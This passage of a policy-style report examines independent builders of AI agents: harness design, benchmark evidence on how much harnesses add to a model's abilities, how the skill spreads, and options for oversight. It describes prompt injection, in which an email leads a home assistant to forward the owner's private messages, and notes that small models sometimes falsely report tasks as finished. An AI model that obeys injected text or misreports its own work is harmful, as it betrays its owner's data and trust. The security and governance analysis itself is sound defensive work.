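# Independent Builders of AI Agents: How the Skill Spreads Beyond Frontier Labs and Whether Builders Should Come Under Norms and Oversight

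## What an AI agent is, and who counts as an independent builder

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human input. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent with the same model inside it can search a mailbox, open a file, fill in a web form, read the response and continue. Building a working agent used to take a company, but one person can now do it at home with a rented or downloaded model, and some of these people release what they make to strangers. This raises the question of whether such independent builders should come under shared safety norms or outside inspection, and whether this should happen before any of them has done serious harm.

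The word "agent" has no settled meaning. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, does the same. It describes a system as more of an agent the harder its goals are, the more complicated its surroundings are, the better it copes with surprises and the less supervision it needs.

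### The parts of an agent

Suppose a bookkeeper who codes in the evenings builds herself an assistant that can read and send her email, open and change files on her laptop, and use a web browser. She asks it to find out when her car insurance runs out and whether she can get it cheaper.

The model, which takes in text and returns text, is the part she did not make. She pays a model provider, the company that supplies it, for each use. Many providers are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. She could instead have chosen an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run without the developer's permission or supervision.

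The rest is the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and feedback. Some engineers call much the same thing a "scaffold". *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart so that its strength can pull the load.

Tools are the operations that the harness offers the model, such as "search mail", "send mail" or "open web page". Memory is text that the harness saves and shows the model later, in the same task or weeks afterwards. Permissions determine which operations can run. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes three settings for each action in the company's own products: always allow, needs approval, and block. The bookkeeper's permissions are a short list in a file. Authors list different parts, and Anthropic adds the environment, meaning where the agent runs and what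 it can reach from there. The same assistant could do much more damage on an office laptop inside a company network than on the bookkeeper's own laptop.

A run begins when the harness puts together a long text containing the bookkeeper's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any saved notes that look relevant, and her request. It sends this to the model, which returns a request to search the mailbox for "car insurance renewal". The harness extracts that request, checks it against the permissions, finds that searching needs no approval, and runs the search. Four emails come back. The harness adds them to the text and sends everything to the model again, which now returns a request for the document attached to the newest email. After a dozen rounds, the text includes a renewal date and three quotes from the web, and the model returns a request to email one of the insurers. Sending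 needs approval, so the harness stops and shows her the draft. The run ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request, or when it hits a limit on the number of rounds.

Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes the same loop and what goes wrong when a piece is missing. Without a limit on rounds, the loop can run forever. Without a permission check, a bad choice by the model can directly affect the owner's files. Without a way to condense a long record, the agent loses track of its task. Liu also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. A script that sends each morning's email to a model and saves the summaries is a workflow, no matter how good the model is.

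A harness can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them built for programming work. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines, which contain a loop, one tool, a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported scores on a standard test of software repair fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the figures come from different models and dates. According to the paper, the larger systems add safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extensions. A beginner's agent can therefore do its job well with hardly any safeguards, and she will not be able to tell from its everyday performance that they are missing.

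Macedo's definition of a harness requires a loop, tools, active management of the model's input, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. An assistant whose only safeguard is a written request to be careful lacks such a control, so Macedo would not call it a harness. This standard is sensible for engineers, but it would exclude many careless builders, so the wider sense of the word is more useful for discussing oversight.

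Agent-building skill is the ability to design, test and run a harness so that a model completes long tasks reliably, and copying a hundred lines of code takes little of it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls the practice harness engineering, which includes adapting, debugging and evaluating a harness as well as designing it.

The abilities that make the bookkeeper's assistant useful also make it vulnerable. Her instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model can confuse them. A stranger could therefore send her an email that tells the assistant to collect her private messages and forward them. This is called prompt injection, in which someone writes text for an agent to read and mistake for an instruction. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, gives almost the same example.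 It names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reaching private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with the outside world. A home assistant with email, files and a browser has all three from the start. It would help if the bookkeeper let the assistant write only to addresses on a list, but it could still leak data through the browser, because a web address can itself contain stolen data.

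### How much the agent does alone

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | The user's role | The insurance errand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The bookkeeper does the searching; the assistant suggests search terms and summarises a policy when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | The assistant gathers quotes while she works out what cover she needs, and she can take over any step |
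| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, asking about her preferences as it goes |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant works alone and comes to her only when it gets stuck or before a consequential step such as a payment |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant changes her insurer by itself; she can read the log and has an off-switch |

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can operate at level 1 while a weak one runs unattended. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocommunications and media regulator, also distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator may work unsupervised without causing harm.

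Levels 4 and 5 may differ by a single word in the bookkeeper's permissions file. She may also move from level 4 to level 5 without editing the file. Anthropic reports that people sometimes tune out repeated approval requests, and an owner who clicks "yes" to everything is in practice an observer.

### Builders, operators and the people around them

Outside that essay, "operator" is a useful term for whoever starts an agent and gives it its goals and permissions, whether or not they built it. The bookkeeper is both builder and operator. If her brother installs a copy and connects it to his own mailbox, he operates that copy, but she is still its builder. A framework author publishes reusable software that others use to make agents, and may never learn who those people are. Barbaste and colleagues note that the line between a framework and a finished harness is disappearing, so one person can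 easily be both framework author and builder of the same piece of software.

Shavit and colleagues illustrate why the roles matter with an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company deploying it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have required a human's consent. With a home-built agent, the deployer and the user are often the same person, so two of those four chances to prevent the mistake depend on one person thinking of them.

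An independent builder is an individual or small group that starts, builds and releases its own agents outside a frontier lab or large company. *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar definition to recruit 28 developers in China for interviews. The definition excludes freelancers, because a client starts their work and sets the requirements. It also excludes ordinary users of agents that someone else built and keeps running, operators who only run what others have made, and framework authors who publish parts but no agents. A startup with staff, investors and a security lead doesn't count as a small group here, though nobody has set the number of people at which a group stops qualifying.

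"Releases" should include putting an agent to work on live accounts, but not testing it on a dummy mailbox. The bookkeeper may never publish her code, but once the assistant runs on her real email account, it can write to anyone, and its mistakes affect other people. A rule that applied only to published software would not cover her.

Some cases are hard to classify. Someone who installs OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and edits only the text file that sets its personality is an operator, because she has only chosen among the options that the software's developers provided. But writing prose can also count as building. Liu points out that plain text files now contain much of an agent's procedure, so a page of instructions for reading invoices and paying the small ones each Friday is a piece of harness design. If she writes that page, or a plug-in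 (a packaged add-on that gives an agent a new ability), she has begun to build. Even as an operator, she can do plenty of harm by granting the agent too much access, and measures aimed only at builders would not apply to her.

Two friends who form a company and sell an agent are still independent builders under the definition, because incorporating does not make them large. Unlike the bookkeeper, though, they have customers, contracts and legal duties. Zhang and colleagues excluded people developing agents in companies or startups, so their findings may not apply to the two friends.

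A lab employee who builds an agent at the weekend is harder to classify. She may be an expert in agent safety, but her employer's reviewers never see the project. It makes most sense to apply the definition to the project rather than the person. If she started it herself and releases it under her own name, she is an independent builder for that agent, though still a lab employee in her day job. If she uses her employer's unreleased models or internal tools, the project is no longer outside the lab, and the lab should answer for it.

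### Norms, oversight and the measures in between

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval and criticism, without legal penalties. For example, builders might come to expect that an agent never emails strangers without its owner's consent, and might criticize anyone who releases one that does. Oversight is an arrangement in which someone other than the builder can inspect, question or stop what the builder does. Writing on agents often uses "human oversight" to mean a person watching the agent. The bookkeeper who approves every email her agent sends provides oversight in that sense, even though nobody oversees her work as its builder.

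Shavit and colleagues proposed baseline practices for developers, deployers and users, and noted that these practices could later inform regulation or the standard of care that courts apply.

The possible measures run from mild to severe. Advice leaves the builder to decide whether to follow it. IMDA's framework is an example, though it addresses organisations and assumes that they have product and cybersecurity teams. Training takes some of the builder's time and is meant to change what she knows. Disclosure means that she tells others what the agent can do, which tools it has and what it does without asking. In expert review, a qualified outsider examines the agent. The closest design in the literature is the "autonomy certificate" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The developer submits a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and a third party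 runs its own tests before certifying that level. Registration puts the builder on a list that an authority keeps. Under licensing, the most severe measure, she may not release an agent until the authority agrees, and the authority can withdraw its consent.

This order assumes that each measure takes its usual form, but a government could make disclosure compulsory or keep a voluntary register. More binding measures also don't always reveal more about an agent. A compulsory register that contains only names reveals less than a voluntary line-by-line review.

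Overseeing builders also requires finding them. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power from a handful of suppliers, which gives governments a point of control. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) observe that control over agents is far more diffuse because the software that turns a model into an agent needs no central training run.

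Early oversight means oversight that begins before there is evidence that independent builders cause serious harm. An accident at a frontier lab does not count as such evidence. Simons and colleagues take another sense of "early" from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technique. In Winner's sense it is already rather late, because home-built agents are in use.

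### Careless builders and attackers

Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, vulnerabilities and abuse, which the bookkeeper's assistant can illustrate. It fails if it misreads a renewal notice and cancels the wrong policy. It has a vulnerability if a stranger can take it over by sending an email. It is abuse if someone builds the same assistant to go through other people's mailboxes. In the first two cases the builder meant well but may have been careless, while in the third the agent does what its builder wanted.

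Measures that help with carelessness may do nothing about malice. A good guide to permissions could prevent the cancelled policy and limit the harm from the hostile email, but an attacker has no use for it. He can also lie on a disclosure form and stay off a register, although a duty to register would at least let the authorities act against him before they could prove any other offence. Measures aimed at malice may likewise miss carelessness. A model provider that monitors its accounts for signs of crime will probably notice nothing odd in the bookkeeper's traffic, which looks normal until something goes wrong.

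Someone other than the builder can also be to blame. A malicious operator can misuse an agent that was built with care. A lab can release a new version of its model that is worse at telling instructions from content, which makes the bookkeeper's assistant easier to hijack although she has changed nothing. When an attacker uses an email to steal her messages, both the attacker and the builder who left the assistant vulnerable contribute to the theft. The apparent value of training builders will therefore depend partly on whether an incident report records the attacker or the builder as the cause.

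## How much a builder's work adds to a model's abilities

Whether agent-building skill is worth governing depends first on how much it adds to what a model can do. If a model performs about equally well in any harness, the people who write harnesses need no special attention, and governance can focus on who can use which model. But if a good harness lets a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail, rules that cover only models would miss a separate source of ability.

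### Separating the model from the harness

Every score on a test of agents reflects both the model and the harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, ask whether an agent's performance is limited by the model, the harness or the fit between them. Researchers can find out by holding either the model or the harness fixed and varying the other.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) did this with GAIA, a set of questions that each have one short correct answer, which takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning to find. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions for two of Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.7. One harness is a plain loop like the one in the bookkeeper's assistant. The other makes the model act in turn as a planner, a worker and a judge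 who can send the work back.

| | Plain loop | Three roles | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 19.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 27.9 |
| Gain from the larger model | 24.4 | 33.0 | |

Moving from Haiku in the plain loop to Opus in the three-role harness gains 52.3 percentage points. Changing only the model gains 24.4 and changing only the harness gains 19.3, so the remaining 8.6 points appear only when both change. Because of this overlap, there is no single correct answer to how much of Opus's 83.7% comes from the harness. In the table, Haiku in the three-role harness comes close to Opus in the plain loop, so a builder who can afford only the small model can make up most of the difference by building a better harness.

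### Three harnesses and five models

Starace, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and method before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The third harness in the study has the model write a complete plan without any tools, then gives the plan to a fresh session to carry out. The five models were current in spring 2026. Each pairing of model and harness had three attempts at each of 53 easier and 86 harder questions. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished.

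The main measure was the gap, in percentage points, between a model's best and worst harness. A software fault affected some runs, so the table gives the gap both with those runs counted as failures and with them left out.

| Model | Easier, all runs | Easier, faulty runs left out | Harder, all runs | Harder, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
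| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline figure of 28 points is the gap between Opus's scores in the three-role harness and the plain loop on the harder questions, excluding runs stopped by a technical fault. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software could not handle, and the run stopped. This happened only with Anthropic's models and only in the two more elaborate harnesses. It ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs in the three-role harness. Opus got 180 answers right in that harness, or 84% of the unaffected runs, compared with 56% in the plain loop. If the stopped runs count as failures, its score falls to 70% and the gap to 14 points.

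Leaving out the 43 runs assumes that they would have gone as well as the others. This is doubtful, because the fault arose after the software trimmed earlier web addresses from a long record, and long runs are probably harder than average. The real gap for Opus is most likely between 14 and 28 points.

The plain loop also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Tools are part of the harness, so the gap is still a harness effect, but it doesn't show that three roles work better than one. The two elaborate harnesses had the same tools. On the harder questions, excluding faulty runs, Opus did equally well in both, Haiku did 26 points better with three roles, and Gemini did 11 points better with the plan written in advance. A builder therefore can't assume that a design that suits one model will suit another.

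Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. Anthropic's three models fit this prediction on the easier questions once the faulty runs are left out. The gaps were 25, 13 and 3 points, from weakest model to strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained the most. A prediction that advance planning would help most on questions with attached documents also failed, though only sixteen questions had them.

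A poor choice of harness can also reduce a model's abilities. On the easier questions, Haiku answered 46% correctly in the plain loop and 23% when it had to plan everything first. Planning first sounds more careful, and a builder who switched to it would have discovered the drop only by testing.

### A study in which the gains shrank

Three months later, *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported results for programming agents that seem to suggest the opposite. The study compared mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines described earlier, with OpenCode, a much more elaborate open-source product. It ran both with ten open-weight models from two Chinese families, Qwen and DeepSeek.

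In the first test, SWE-bench Pro, an agent has to repair reported bugs in real software. OpenCode's advantage over the small harness fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model solved 34.3% of the tasks in OpenCode and 33.7% in the small harness. In a sample of 300 tasks, these differences are about 18, 8 and 2 tasks, so luck could account for some of the narrowing. But a public leaderboard for an older version of the test shows a similar decline. The OpenHands harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

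In two other tests in the same paper, only the stronger models gained reliably from OpenCode, whereas the results above suggest that each new model needs a harness less. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. In GitTaskBench, it does varied jobs in which it has to work out the goal and find a way to reach it using existing code. Moving the strongest Qwen model from the small harness to OpenCode raised its ProgramBench score from 42.9 to 51.7.

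### How both results can be true

Starace suggests a ceiling effect as one possible explanation. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly in a plain loop has little left to gain. In the plain loop, Opus scored 83% on Starace's easier questions, where the choice of harness hardly mattered, and 56% on the harder ones, where it mattered a great deal. The other explanation is that a stronger model has more ability for a poor harness to waste. The data are not enough to tell which is right.

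The strongest DeepSeek model failed on about two thirds of the bug repairs in either harness, so a simple ceiling does not explain those results. Hu and colleagues point out that these repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, usually with small edits to a few files, and that developers may have trained their models specifically on such work. If so, the newest models have already learned the routine that an elaborate harness would otherwise supply. The bugs they still fail to fix are presumably hard for reasons that extra tools do not address.

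A model can also be too weak to benefit from a harness. DeepSeek-R1, one of the older models in the programming study, improved little in OpenCode, and Haiku did worse when it had to follow its own long plan. All of these results fit the idea that a harness adds most when a task is slightly too hard for the model alone and the model is good enough to use the help. If so, the gains on any particular test would shrink as models improve, while builders would continue to find gains on harder tasks.

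The gain also depends on which components the harness includes. Hu and colleagues added five components to mini-SWE-agent, one at a time, and measured the effect on ProgramBench with the strongest model of each family. Proper tools for reading and editing files raised the scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Helpers with general job descriptions like "architecture design" lowered them. Condensing old parts of the record cut the text sent to the model by more than half but lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because the agent lost details it needed later.

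With everything combined, the scores rose by 7.4 and 6.2 points, about four fifths of what the same models gained from Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial harness. Records of individual runs suggest that the improved harness helped the agent study the original program better before copying it. In rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data, the agent in the small harness tried out the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the improved harness it made 43 trials and passed 68%. With a calendar program, the agent in the small harness made the opposite mistake and started writing after 3 trials. In the improved harness it made 45, and its pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

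One person could write those five components, so an independent builder can get most of the benefit of a commercial product. But OpenCode, which anyone can download, did slightly better. For ordinary programming, a builder's own skill adds much less than the harness does, because free software already provides most of the gain. Skill matters more on tasks that no existing harness handles well.

### Poetiq and the grid puzzles

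The best-known case of a small team beating a frontier lab in this way comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the nonprofit foundation ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online analysis, estimates that the people who tried the puzzles solved at most 53% of them on average.

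In December 2025 the foundation confirmed that a startup called Poetiq had scored 54% on puzzles the foundation keeps hidden from entrants. Google's best system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45%. According to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3*, Poetiq had six people and had not trained a model of its own. Its harness prompted an existing model for a solution, obtained feedback on it and prompted for a better one, until the system rated the answer good enough. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* puts the cost at $30.57 per problem, compared with $77.16 for Google's system.

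Poetiq's system differs from Google's in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. ARC Prize (2025) also reported that the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31% at $0.81 per task without Poetiq's harness. The harness therefore added 23 percentage points and multiplied the cost by about 38. Some of that gain came from using more computing on each puzzle, but this cannot explain all of it, since Google's system cost over twice as much to run as Poetiq's and solved fewer puzzles.

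Poetiq's lead was brief. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% in the same month. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* had GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The foundation tests models on these puzzles without an agent harness, so within a year models alone were scoring far higher than Poetiq had with its harness. Poetiq has since raised $45.8 million, so it may no longer count as a small independent group. Still, six people got a rented model, which ARC Prize had described as scoring 31%, to do something its maker's best system could not.

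### From 30% to 100% on the games

The foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score rewards finishing in few moves compared with people playing for the first time. In 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA reported that its research harness, AVO, scored 100% with Claude Opus 5, whose baseline was about 30%. AVO keeps what the agent has learned from one session to the next, and a supervising component redirects the agent when it stops making progress.

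NVIDIA itself says that the 70-point difference does not measure what the harness added. AVO played the 25 public games, which anybody can study. The baseline of 30.16%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from the foundation's official test, which uses hidden games, and from a different setting for how long the model reasons. ARC Prize rates the public games as harder than the hidden ones, but a builder can tune a harness to games she has seen.

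ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* suggests how much such tuning can matter. The foundation built one harness with as much human knowledge of the public games as possible, and it scored 95.3%, while the foundation's adaptation of OpenClaw, the general-purpose assistant, scored 5.2%. Among the independent builders' entries on the same list, one by a single author has a self-reported score of 99.9% at a cost of $654, and another has a self-reported 99.0% for $400. None of these scores measures how the agents would do on games their builders had never seen.

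A later test avoids these problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses with the same model on the same hidden games. In the foundation's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. At the "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness for $40,705, and 99.9% in the other for $18,817. At the "low" setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

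This is the largest effect in any of the controlled comparisons, but crediting it to builders would be misleading. The standard harness discards reasoning that the model has already done, so the comparison measures the harm from a poor harness as much as the benefit of a good one. OpenAI also designed the better features. In The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings in such tests as long as every customer can use them. Builders can get the gain by turning such settings on, but those who don't know about them may conclude that the model is much weaker than it is.

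In this case the model provider had taken over part of the harness builder's job. ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that general improvements to harnesses would end up inside commercial AI systems, and Guo and colleagues describe developers training models themselves to plan, use tools and recover from errors. The successful setup here also condensed the record, although condensing lowered scores on ProgramBench. Knowing when a technique helps may therefore remain useful even after everyone has it.

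### From puzzles to open-ended work

ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The measurements above also call for caution because nearly all of them come from work that a machine can mark. GAIA questions have one correct answer, and rebuilt programs have tests to pass. A loop like Poetiq's needs a way to tell whether an attempt was any good, and ARC Prize concluded that AI systems could reliably automate a type of task if the model knew enough about the subject and the task gave feedback that a program could check.

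The bookkeeper's insurance errand is only partly like this. Her harness can check that a quote covers the right car and starts on the right date, but not whether the cheaper policy suits her. If the model is asked to judge its own recommendation, it may only repeat the original mistake. A better harness would probably improve the assistant's accuracy with paperwork more than the quality of its advice.

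Some evidence suggests that harnesses carry over between very different tasks. NVIDIA had earlier used AVO to speed up a demanding calculation on its graphics chips. The agent worked for seven days, explored more than 500 approaches and produced code up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's standard library and up to 10.5% faster than a leading alternative. This was valuable engineering work rather than a puzzle, but compilers and timers immediately showed whether each change had worked. The result therefore extends the evidence to long tasks, but not to open-ended ones. The 54 tasks in GitTaskBench are closer to open-ended work, and only the stronger models gained on them.

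Some harmful tasks provide the feedback that the methods used on puzzles need. An attacker can see whether an attempt to break into an account succeeded or whether a fraudulent message got a reply. The methods may therefore help an attacker more than they help the bookkeeper, though none of these studies tested that.

The scores also don't measure whether an agent stayed within its permissions. Starace cites a large 2026 study in which David Gringras tested six frontier models and found that the choice of harness had little effect on measured safety when the question format was the same. If that holds more widely, a builder can make an agent much more capable without making the underlying model any safer.

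### What this means for rules about models

If harnesses add a lot, a rule based only on models will miss part of what people can do with them. A frontier lab might test a new model for a dangerous ability in a plain loop, find that it usually fails, and release it. A builder with a better harness could then get it to succeed, as Poetiq did with Gemini 3 Pro on a harmless task. Leaderboard figures collected by Hu and colleagues suggest that the part missed can be large. On a standard programming test, the best and worst harnesses for the same model differed by 19.4 points, compared with 22.8 points between the Claude models in the same harness.

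That is not yet an argument for overseeing builders, because the lab could also run its tests in the best harnesses available. Better testing would catch gains from known techniques, such as preserving the model's reasoning, but would be less likely to catch gains from a design that someone invents after the release. The provider can still respond by restricting access to a rented model, but not to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

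If harnesses add little, as in bug repair with the newest models, access to models matters most, and inspecting individual builders' work would achieve little. How much a harness adds to a given task can change within months. A rule about a particular harness technique could easily take a year to write, and by then models might no longer need the technique. Rules about which accounts an agent can reach and which actions need approval would not go out of date in this way, because those choices matter more as models become more capable.

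## How the skill of building agents spreads

Someone who wants her own agent can obtain a model, a finished agent, or the skill of building one. Getting a model by subscription or download takes minutes, but a provider can end rented access by closing the account. Finished agents spread by copying. When the bookkeeper's brother installs her assistant, he does not learn how it works, so if it starts losing track of long email threads, he will not know where to look for the problem. The skill spreads only when a person learns to design, test and run a harness, and nobody can take it away afterwards.

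If people have to learn most of the skill of building agents through long practice, the number of builders will grow slowly, and they will probably know other builders, from whom they can also pick up habits of caution. If people can download most of it, the number will probably grow faster, and new builders probably won't have those contacts.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people learn only by practice. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied weapons design and define it as knowledge that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into words or symbols. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions in that form, which people can store, copy and pass on without meeting.

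MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, based on the record of how the weapons spread and designers' recollections of the work. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and building them again would partly require reinventing them. In a summary for The Independent, they described how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many for engineering that the physicists had underestimated.

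A harness can be as short as 100 lines, and anyone can read its loop, tool descriptions and permissions in published code. Barbaste and colleagues provide a 90-line harness to copy, which follows ten of their eighteen design recommendations. But code seldom records what its author tried and dropped, and much of the remaining skill seems to lie in knowing that. Starace's failed predictions suggest that even a careful researcher cannot tell in advance which harness will suit which model.

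Choosing the right tests also takes judgement. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents an open-source harness for small open-weight models. The harness had 625 automatic tests, but an audit still found four defects they had missed, because the tests checked something close to each broken part and not the part itself.

The same project also turned some tacit knowledge into code. Small models often stop with files missing, repeat one step until time runs out, or report success without checking. Wang and Huang blame a lack of "procedural control knowledge", which includes knowing when a claim to have finished is false and how many resources a step may use. Larger models have this knowledge, and Mingbird's harness supplies it to models that don't. When the model declares a task complete, the harness checks the working folder and rejects the claim if something is missing. On eighteen tasks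 not used in the design, switching off five of the six such interventions lowered the score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting the same instruction in the task text did not restore the score. A beginner who downloads Mingbird therefore gets help that a written guide would not have given her.

The comparison with weapons fails because a bomb requires much more than tacit knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists requirements that include enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists, money and a test site. The bookkeeper needs a laptop and a model, and she can try a change and see the result within minutes. This lets her develop a feel for the work on her own, although part of it will stop being useful when she switches to a new model. The need for tacit knowledge slows her down but doesn't prevent her from building agents.

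People also have a stake in how tacit the skill appears. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observed that disagreements about what tacit knowledge includes and how much it matters line up with social interests. Consultants who build agents gain if customers believe the work takes years of experience, while companies that sell easy tools gain if customers believe it takes none.

### Code, frameworks and low-code tools

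Published source code is the most direct channel, because a newcomer can run it, change a line and see what happens. Experienced teams also copy. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same harnesses from April and July 2026 and found that by July, OpenAI's Codex had adopted, word for word, the names that Anthropic's Claude Code uses for the points where users can insert their own commands. Codex had also gained a tool for importing Claude Code's settings.

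Short programs probably teach more than long ones. Smaller imitations of OpenClaw were appearing within three months of its first version. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy liked one of them, NanoClaw, because its core had only about 4,000 lines, few enough for him to keep in his head (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Frameworks offer ready-made parts, so a builder can assemble an agent without writing its loop. Hu, Liu and Rong (*Trustless Autonomy*, 2025) write that frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen make this trivial. Yet Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied, which total about four million lines of code, imports a general-purpose framework. The teams behind them wrote their own loops. Frameworks therefore seem to matter more for getting beginners started than for advanced work, though a sample of well-known programming harnesses is weak evidence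 of what hobbyists do. If so, safety features built into frameworks would reach many beginners but miss some of the most capable builders.

Low-code platforms replace most programming with menus and forms. Their users learn which options exist but little about how those options work, so these platforms spread finished agents more than skill. Their advertising can also overstate what the product does. In February 2026 the founder of AI.com promoted it as a version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skills, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name.

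### Plug-ins

A plug-in spreads only a small piece of know-how. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) describes OpenClaw's plug-ins as small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for jobs ranging from organising files to trading on financial markets and automating the owner's dating. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support plug-ins in the same file format, so a plug-in can spread well beyond the agent it was written for.

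Plug-ins also let people contribute even if they could never write a harness. A bookkeeper knows how to match a bank statement against receipts, and if she writes the procedure down clearly, thousands of strangers' agents can follow it. But those strangers don't get her sense of when the procedure goes wrong, for example when a supplier sends the same invoice twice.

Agents have started to write plug-ins too. According to AI Engineer, OpenClaw's Skill Workshop feature lets an agent propose a procedure. The user reviews the draft and can revise it or approve it as written before activating it.

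### Competitions and open-weight models

Some competitions pay builders to publish what they would otherwise keep to themselves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) announced the winners of a $37,500 prize for open-source solutions to its games, which come without instructions. Two of the three winning entries started from a template the foundation had published. The foundation advises newcomers to copy a template or a winning entry and improve on it, so the best work of one round becomes the starting point for the next.

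The winners' notes are useful because they report what failed, which other builders would normally learn only by wasting weeks of their own. Tufa Labs, which came first, found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third, built a system for generating several possible moves and choosing among them, but his best run had all of it switched off. He also warned that results on the public games did not predict the official ranking well.

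All three winners ran open-weight models locally. Tufa Labs used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and the other two used a Gemma model with 31 billion. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and models small enough for an ordinary home computer are even weaker. Mingbird is designed for models with one to nine billion parameters, which fit on a single consumer graphics card.

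A good harness makes up for some of that. In Wang and Huang's own tests, one of the smallest Gemma models scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three rival harnesses. In most of the rivals' failures, the model gave up early or never started, rather than giving a wrong answer. A better harness may therefore help someone with a cheap computer more than it helps someone who rents the best model available.

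The lag gives providers some months to see how customers use a new ability before anyone can run something similar in private. Hu, Liu and Rong point out that the provider of a rented model can stop an agent immediately by banning its owner's account.

### Models that write harnesses themselves

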